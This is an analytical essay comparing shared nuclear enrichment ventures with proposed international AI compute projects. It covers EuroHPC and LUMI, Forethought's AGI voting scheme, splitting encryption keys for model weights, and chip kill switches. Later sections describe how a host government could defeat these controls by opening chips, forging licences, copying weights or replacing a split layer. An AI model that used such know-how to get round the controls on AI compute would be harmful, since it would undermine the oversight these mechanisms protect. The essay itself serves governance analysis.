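LUMI, which EuroHPC bought under an earlier regulation, follows the same pattern. It is housed in Kajaani, Finland, in a data centre owned by CSC, the national computing centre. According to LUMI, its consortium has eleven member countries, including Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, which are outside the EU. Half of the machine's resources go to EuroHPC and half to the consortium, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, and each country's share of the consortium's half depends on how much it paid.

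In the successor, LUMI-AI, shares of computing time closely match financial contributions. The budget is a little over €612 million, half from EuroHPC and half from six countries, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*. Norway is paying €20.4 million, or 3.3% of the budget, for just over 3% of the machine, a drawing right much like Eurodif's.

Each LUMI country hands out its computing time under its own rules. Its researchers can also compete for EuroHPC's half, which reviewers award on scientific and technical merit. Up to 20% of that half can go to companies. LUMI's operators can give time at short notice to urgent work, such as simulations during an epidemic or for national or EU security.

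Finland could quickly shut out a partner. CSC could stop running that country's jobs, and the country would have no hardware to withdraw, since no country has hardware of its own inside LUMI. Finland could not easily hide this, however, because the University of Tartu in Estonia operates the cloud service that LUMI uses for access and billing, so the host is not the only one with records.

The 2021 regulation gives EuroHPC stronger protection for later machines. The host must report audited figures on access time every year, and the EU's Court of Justice hears disputes over the hosting agreement. But that agreement is between EuroHPC and the host, so a partner country's claim to its own computing hours would rest mainly on what the consortium's members had agreed among themselves.

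Other rules stop a host from gaining a permanent advantage. A country that hosts one of the larger machines generally has to wait five years before competing for the next. It can take over a high-end machine after at least five years if the board agrees, and must pay the machine's remaining value. France had no such limits at Tricastin, where it hosted Eurodif's plant and then its successor.

Leaving EuroHPC is also easier than leaving Urenco. A EuroHPC member can leave with six months' notice, and a former member that helped pay for one of the early machines keeps its vote on that machine. A government that left the Treaty of Almelo would immediately lose its vote on the centrifuges.

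### Custody of the machine, but not of its use

No single state can lawfully sell a EuroHPC machine or keep all its computing time, so the machine is in shared custody in those respects. But each country decides what to run in its own share of the computing time, and none has promised to stop training AI models elsewhere. LUMI is mostly a way for its members to share the cost of a computer that few of them would have bought alone.

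The machines' purpose is also easier to change than Eurodif's was. The 2021 regulation required their use to "focus on civilian applications", but the version in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) omits those words. Norway and Switzerland help pay for LUMI but have no vote in the Council. At Eurodif, no one could change the ban on weapons-grade uranium without the consent of every member government.

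The same amendment covers AI gigafactories, planned sites with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as Europe's best existing AI facilities. These come somewhat closer to custody. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which EuroHPC expects industry to lead, pays the rest. If the EU and one state each paid 17%, each would get 17% of the computing time and the consortium would control the other 66%.

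The public funders also form a body whose approval the consortium needs before it:

- changes the gigafactory's ultimate owner
- moves critical equipment out of the EU
- significantly changes the facility's strategic purpose
- gives access to foreign organisations that raise security concerns

This resembles Urenco, where a company runs the business and governments keep a short list of decisions for themselves. Here, though, the states' votes on these decisions depend on how much each has paid, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, so a small contributor has no veto like the one the Dutch have at Urenco. The security rules are aimed mainly at companies from outside the EU, and they give France no right to check what Germany trains in its own computing time.

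No AI gigafactory exists yet. In July, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven, and it expects more than €20 billion of private money (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It later moved one of the two deadlines to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

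EuroHPC and the states plan to buy computing time from the gigafactories as early, dependable customers. If they pay for the time only as they receive it, they will always have money to withhold, which Iran did not at Eurodif after 1979. The amendment leaves the payment terms to later agreements.

### A 52% vote for the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes something much more restrictive, a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author calls the proposal work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is more specific than most, so we can test it in much the same way as we test the nuclear companies.

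The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would train the most advanced models only through the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, mainly those that had not trained large models without permission, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be allocated in proportion to equity, except that companies and private investors would get none.

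Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States can block any major decision alone, because everyone else together has 48% of the votes, well short of the two thirds required. No other founder can do that alone, but any four of them can do it together, because the five founders left in favour would be too few. This second test counts founders equally, so New Zealand's agreement matters as much as that of the United States.

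| | Who can pass a decision alone | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco's Joint Committee | Nobody | Any of the three governments |
| Eurodif in 1977, if France cast Sofidif's votes and a simple majority was enough | France | France |
| Forethought's plan, ordinary decisions | United States | United States |
| Forethought's plan, major decisions | Nobody | United States, any four other founders, or other voters with more than a third of the votes |

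In ordinary decisions, the other members of Forethought's project would have a Banzhaf index of zero, meaning their votes could never change the outcome, as was the case for Eurodif's smaller partners against a French majority. They would have more power over major decisions, though less than Urenco's members had. The Dutch could keep the centrifuge out of Brazil by voting no, but in Forethought's project they would need three other founders to vote with them to block a decision.

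### Shares that carry no vote

The founders also have little margin under the two-thirds rule. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so all nine together would only just reach two thirds. If one founder with an average holding refused, the rest would need votes from countries that had joined later.

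But companies cannot vote, and nobody can vote with shares that the project has not yet sold. Suppose the 23% for sale is either unsold or in private hands, and the project counts only shares that carry votes. The American share of the vote is then:

52 / (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

The United States would pass the two-thirds test without any partner if at least 22 points of the equity carried no vote, since 52/78 is exactly two thirds. Forethought describes the American share as 52% of the votes, so it may have meant to prevent this, but it gives no rule for doing so.

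The agreement of six founders would then be the only real check on the United States. Forethought's summary and main table include that condition, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. Under that draft, the United States might be able to release model weights or amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. This is probably an oversight, but it would be hard to correct after signing.

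### Prices, quotas and the training limit

The draft treaty's list of major decisions also includes the choice of AI company, the exclusion of a new member and the enforcement of the rules. Neither list covers budgets, the price of the project's services or how much computing time each member gets, so the American majority could decide all three.

The United States could also change the limit on training outside the project. Under the draft, a member needs permission to train above 10^27 operations, and the project can vary this figure as algorithms improve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* put most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models below 10^26, a tenth of the proposed limit, so the limit would have to come down soon to have much effect. The list of major decisions includes neither adjusting the limit nor permitting a particular training run. The United States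 could lower the limit for everyone and then approve exceptions for its own developers.

Members would receive votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but no drawing right. Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models over the internet, some equity and a promise that the project would not use AI against their sovereignty. Unlike Iran at Eurodif, a country that received less service than it expected could not point to a contractual amount.

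A founder would still have some ways to respond. It could refuse to buy more equity when the project needed money for its next training run. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need. Forethought also proposes giving every founder access to kill switches for the data centres and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders.

Half the chips would be outside the United States, so the partners could not lose everything in one seizure. But the split does little to discourage the United States from seizing the half on its own soil, because it would then have 50% of the chips instead of a 52% stake. At Urenco, by contrast, a government that seized the plant on its own soil and lost its stake in the others would end up with less capacity than its present share.

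The other founders would each host an average of 6.25% of the chips but hold an average stake of only 1.9%. On this measure alone, they would gain by seizing their sites, though none would have nearly enough chips to match the United States.

### The case for a dominant partner

Forethought defends the American majority mainly on grounds of feasibility. The United States already leads in AI and could build AGI alone. If partners insisted on equal votes, it would probably stay out, leaving them no vote on what it built. It might join if it held 52% of the votes, and its partners would then gain some control over the decisions that matter most.

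In return, the United States' partners would share the cost, supply researchers and secure its access to chips and chipmaking equipment. If this was not enough to persuade the United States, they could threaten to withhold that equipment or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

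The precedent is Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the US vote, which the United States could not get without some European support.

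For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it for good. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

The nuclear record gives this argument some support. Italy, Belgium and Spain accepted a subordinate position at Eurodif because they wanted the fuel. Angarsk is less encouraging, since Russia kept 70% of the shares and only three other countries joined. A guaranteed majority may attract the dominant state but deter the others. However, countries that stayed out of Angarsk could buy enrichment elsewhere, which would not be possible with an AGI project that had a monopoly.

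Equal votes worked at Urenco partly because no founder was far ahead of the other two. In AI the United States is far ahead, but Forethought points out that this lead depends on foreign suppliers more than the American lead in satellites did. If Dutch and Japanese threats to withhold equipment are credible enough to persuade the United States to join, those countries should be able to bargain for more than a share of 15% split eight ways.

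Intelsat's partners also accepted American control because it was temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States had promised to renegotiate. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

Forethought's draft treaty makes a similar promise to renegotiate, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The American lead might have grown by then, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its lead to grow. A partner that had held a controlling vote over the world's most capable AI for five years would have little reason to give it up, so a promise to renegotiate is worth much less here than it was for satellites.

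### Leaving the superpowers out

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving out both the United States and China. The plan, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some chips but not enough to keep up alone. Members would pool chips in a few main facilities and have guaranteed access to the resulting models. Access might depend on how much money, chips, data or staff each member contributed.

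The blueprint has no voting formula. It asks for quick decisions and warns against long searches for consensus, which suggests a voting rule other than Urenco's unanimity.

The blueprint lets the founders choose whether to give each member a copy of the weights or have a central operator run the model for everyone. If its partners refused it access, a member with a copy could keep running the model on its own chips. Under a central operator, it would have nothing left to use, just as Iran got no enriched uranium from Eurodif.

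Under this design, members would not depend on an American host, but they would still depend on American technology. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, mostly from American companies. Members are also far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States.

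Cheap American models could be another obstacle, as cheap American uranium was for a shared European plant in the 1950s. Abecassis and colleagues accept that importing a finished model costs little at first, so some finance ministries may prefer to import.

### One organisation for most of the chips

A proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would include the superpowers and put most of the world's frontier chips in a few monitored sites. It would begin with a strong executive modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which integrated the coal and steel industries of countries that had recently been at war. At first the organisation would use the chips mainly to develop safe AI and defences against the misuse of AI. States would later receive growing quotas of computing time. These quotas could depend more on population and need than on a state's current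 lead in AI.

The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules, though harsher penalties would require broader agreement among members. A state that thought it had lost its quota unfairly would have to win over other members. A minority with perhaps 30% of the votes could stop all computing, but this would not restore anyone's quota. Urenco's vetoes are similarly much better at blocking an action than at making a partner deliver.

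Quotas based on need would address the objection of countries that rejected the nuclear suppliers' offers in 2006 and 2007 because they would have remained customers permanently. The plan resembles Germany's proposal for an IAEA-run enrichment plant on extraterritorial land, which was never built. However, countries would lose a protection that nuclear customers had, since a country that fell out with this organisation would find few chips elsewhere, while a Eurodif customer could look for another seller.

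### A fuel bank for computing time

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper that considers several possible international bodies, draws on a more modest precedent, the IAEA fuel bank. It cites Rauf's history of the bank in support of a body that would widen access to advanced AI. Such a body could give computing time, or the use of a model, to countries that could not get them on the market.

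The fuel bank is a better precedent for replacing a lost supply than for widening access. A country must have a working reactor and pay the full cost of restocking before it can take any uranium. An AI body with the same terms would help a country whose cloud provider had cut it off for political reasons, but not one that could never afford the service.

To widen access, the AI body would need donors to pay for computing time every year, whereas the fuel bank's donors could pay once because uranium can be stored. Many countries would want cheap computing time at the same time, so the body would also need a rule for choosing between applicants, which the fuel bank lacks. A country that the AI body turned down would have to go back to the suppliers it had been trying to avoid.

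## Dividing keys and off switches among partners

The partners in the uranium arrangements all depended on the host to respect their rights. The IAEA can lock and seal its cylinders in Kazakhstan, but Kazakh police guard the building. AI partners might not have to trust the host as much, because engineers can encrypt a model or design a chip so that it does not work without the partners' consent.

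Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and adding kill switches in case the United States takes over the joint project's data centres after creating AGI. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty mentions neither the encryption nor the kill switches.

### Splitting a key

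Encryption turns the weights into a file that nobody can read without the key, a secret number. Partners can therefore control an enormous file by controlling a short key. A partner who held the whole key could use the weights without the others. If the partners instead split the key into nine parts and took one each, losing any part would lock everyone out permanently.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a method, now called threshold secret sharing, that splits a key into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild the key and any fewer reveal nothing about it. The method works because two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and t a polynomial of degree t − 1. The key is the curve's value at x = 0, and each partner receives a different point on the curve.

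Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three partners should be able to rebuild it. The person dividing the key picks a random slope, say 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

Partner A receives f(1) = 10. Partner B receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and partner C receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0.

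| Partners | Slope (mod 11) | Key (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 − 10 = −8 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| A and C | (5 − 10)/2 = 6/2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| B and C | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4 = 7 |

On its own, Partner A knows only that f(1) = 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. All eleven keys are equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the key, and a faster computer would not help. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same with a larger prime in place of 11.

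Padlocks could do the same job but would be inconvenient. Shamir cites a puzzle in which a cabinet must open only when at least six of eleven scientists are present, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist. By the same method, Forethought's nine founders would need 126 locks and 56 keys each, whereas secret sharing requires each founder to hold only one number.

### Six of nine founders

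If each founder holds one key share and the threshold is six, any six founders can unlock the weights and any four can block unlocking by refusing. The United States alone can neither unlock the weights nor stop the others from doing so. The founders could still unlock the weights if three key shares were lost, and a thief who stole five would learn nothing from them.

Six other founders could unlock the weights even after the United States had lawfully voted against it, although the project's voting rules let the United States block any major decision. The United States would probably object and might ask for more key shares. Shamir's scheme allows this by giving important members several shares each. If the United States held five shares, the other founders held one each, and unlocking required nine of the 13, the United States could block unlocking alone but would need four partners to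 unlock the weights.

Secret sharing can also deal with a partner that leaves. The remaining partners can replace their key shares without changing the key, by using a new curve with the same value at x = 0. In the example, a slope of 5 would give A, B and C the new numbers 1, 6 and 0. If A left with its old number, 10, and then stole B's new number, 6, the two would give the wrong key, 3. But the partners who stay must destroy their old numbers, because any two old numbers would still rebuild the key.

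### Keeping control while the model runs

A chip normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. When six founders agree to run the model, some machine has to combine their key shares, and that machine would probably be in the host's building. Shamir's example is a device that signs company cheques by briefly rebuilding the key and then destroying it. A host that tampered with such a device could keep the key or copy the decrypted weights, and could then run the model without asking the founders again.

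Partners could avoid this if nobody ever had to rebuild the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to compute on data that stays encrypted. Several sites create a joint encryption key, and each keeps its own secret part. Every site must contribute a partial decryption before anyone can read a result, so no site can read the others' data alone. The demonstrations use small statistical models, including one fitted to lymphoma data. Computing on encrypted numbers is much slower than ordinary computing, and a frontier model is vastly larger than these. In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed this kind of joint control over AI models among the field's unsolved problems.

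Partners could also split the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a model whose weights are divided between two data centres, so that neither can produce an answer without the other. One of them might hold only a single layer. A partner running that site could stop the model by disconnecting the site. However, the host would have all the other layers and might be able to train a replacement for the missing one.

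A third approach is to encrypt the weights so that they can be decrypted only inside a sealed part of particular chips. The same paper warns that this would probably not withstand a physical attack unless the chips were substantially hardened, and a host has unrestricted physical access to them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still treats such hardware as a research goal and calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

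As an alternative, Belfield suggests that the project securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. The host could not then cut anyone off from that model, but no partner could veto another's use of it.

### Chips that stop without permission

An off switch controls the chips instead of the weights. An "off" signal would be unreliable, because whoever has the chip can disconnect it from the network. Designers therefore prefer a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps authorising it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these authorisations, or licences, to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing.

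Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a design in detail:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the chip stops working when it reaches zero.

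The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The chip contains only the public half of the key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who took the chip apart would find no secret.

Petrie would put thousands of these checks on each chip, with every check controlling a small but essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. One check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

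Sharing the off switch would require several partners to approve each licence that keeps the chips running. A host that expelled its partners from a joint enrichment plant would still have working centrifuges, but if it expelled them from a shared AI compute centre, the chips would stop when their last licence expired.

Shorter licences limit how much computing the host could do if it seized the facility. If it did so just after a three-month renewal, it could complete a 90-day training run, but with weekly licences it could complete at most 8% of the run. If licences are too short, however, a broken cable could stop everyone's work. Petrie suggests making them last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a back-up.

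### How ready the switches are

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that some existing chips could support licences within a year through a change to their firmware, the basic software built into them. Attackers with expensive equipment might defeat this version, though perhaps not on thousands of chips. The stronger design from 2025 needs new chips, which take years to develop. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also include licensing in their plan for a worldwide "pause button", and acknowledge that some of the plan's hardware changes are not ready for use.

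Ansari rated the main options in April 2026 and found that off switches built into chips still needed research and development. Joint control, in which several parties must sign before a training run can start, was "speculative" and had no prototype. Nobody had settled how the parties would manage their keys or what should happen if one of them failed to respond.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A joint facility might be able to use it sooner, because it buys its own chips and would not have to wait for others to replace theirs.

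The feasibility of even a simpler task, tracking where chips are, is still in dispute. A US bill would require tracking for advanced AI chips, and the industry's trade association has called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do it.

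One company, OpenAI, has a fast switch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the switch, which also stops the models' output if the system itself fails. This is good evidence that software can stop AI work quickly across a large research operation, but poor evidence about a switch shared between states. OpenAI's staff run the system and want it to work, while a host government that had seized a facility would try to disable it.

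### What a host could still do

Petrie designed the off switch mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a government openly attacking the chips as a harder case. A host government is that harder case, because it could spend months opening chips in its own laboratories. It might also find a flaw in the signature method and issue its own licences, so Petrie recommends putting several different signature methods on each chip.

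The switch could also be compromised from the start if the host's companies designed the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires that outsiders be able to check a chip's security system and trust that it has no backdoor. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips. This differs from black-box supply of centrifuges, where the supplier wants the machines to stay closed. The host must not tamper with the chips, but its partners need to open some of them.

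Off switches also have no effect on chips outside the scheme. A host that had copied the weights could run the model on chips that need no licence, which include most existing chips.

The host can always stop the facility by cutting the power, and its laws may give it other ways to do so. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes an American proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train. If such a law covered a joint project, the United States could stop the project's work on American soil without asking any partner. The partners' switches can stop the host from using the chips, but they cannot make the host keep the chips running for anyone else.

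A switch may still deter a host even if the host could eventually break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rivals deciding whether to keep an AI agreement. A state does better by keeping it if

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

where U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. If U is 2, the limit falls to 56%.

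The United States would be far ahead of its partners in Forethought's project, so without a switch its q might be close to 100%. With U at 1.5, it would keep the agreement only if it thought a race had more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe. A switch that delayed the United States for a year or two might lower q enough to change that decision, but only if the delay gave someone else a real chance of catching up.

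### One partner or several

Forethought does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use the kill switches. If any one founder could stop the facility, a host would find it hard to get away with seizing it. But any founder could also threaten a shutdown to get more computing time or an unrelated concession. Iran had nothing to withhold from Eurodif after 1979, but with a kill switch it could have stopped the plant until France repaid its loan.

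A simple calculation shows what the partners would gain and lose by requiring four of the nine founders to act together. Suppose each founder has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to stop the facility without good reason, and that when the host breaks the rules, each of the other eight is willing to act with the same probability. Suppose also that they all decide independently.

| | Any one founder can stop it | Four must agree |
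|---|---|---|
| Unjustified stop within a year | 37% | 0.06% |
| Stopping a host that breaks the rules, if each partner is 70% likely to act | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| The same, if each partner is 30% likely to act | 94% | 19% |

Requiring four founders is clearly better if most of them would stand up to the host, but it leaves little protection if they are timid. They also would not decide independently, because most of the founders in Forethought's plan depend on the United States for their defence, and American pressure could discourage several at once. The Dutch gave way over Brazil's uranium under pressure from only Britain and West Germany.

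*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a compromise for chips that enforce rules set by several governments. All the governments must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months. A majority can extend the existing rules, so no single government can stop every chip by refusing to sign new ones. Similarly, under the Treaty of Almelo, one refusal blocks new business but lets existing business continue.

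This compromise can still permit coercion. If three governments share control, two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. The danger is greater if one government has secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, because it could help to block the extension and disable the others' chips while its own kept running.

The same paper considers letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused to issue one. This would protect users from coercion, but it would be useless against a host that could issue licences itself.

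Partners could lower the stakes by applying the veto only to chips used for developing new models. A partner could then stop the next training run without cutting off the existing models that hospitals or public services depend on. The chips running those models would keep working during a dispute, but with restrictions that prevented anyone from using them for development. According to the paper, such permanent permissions will probably be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.
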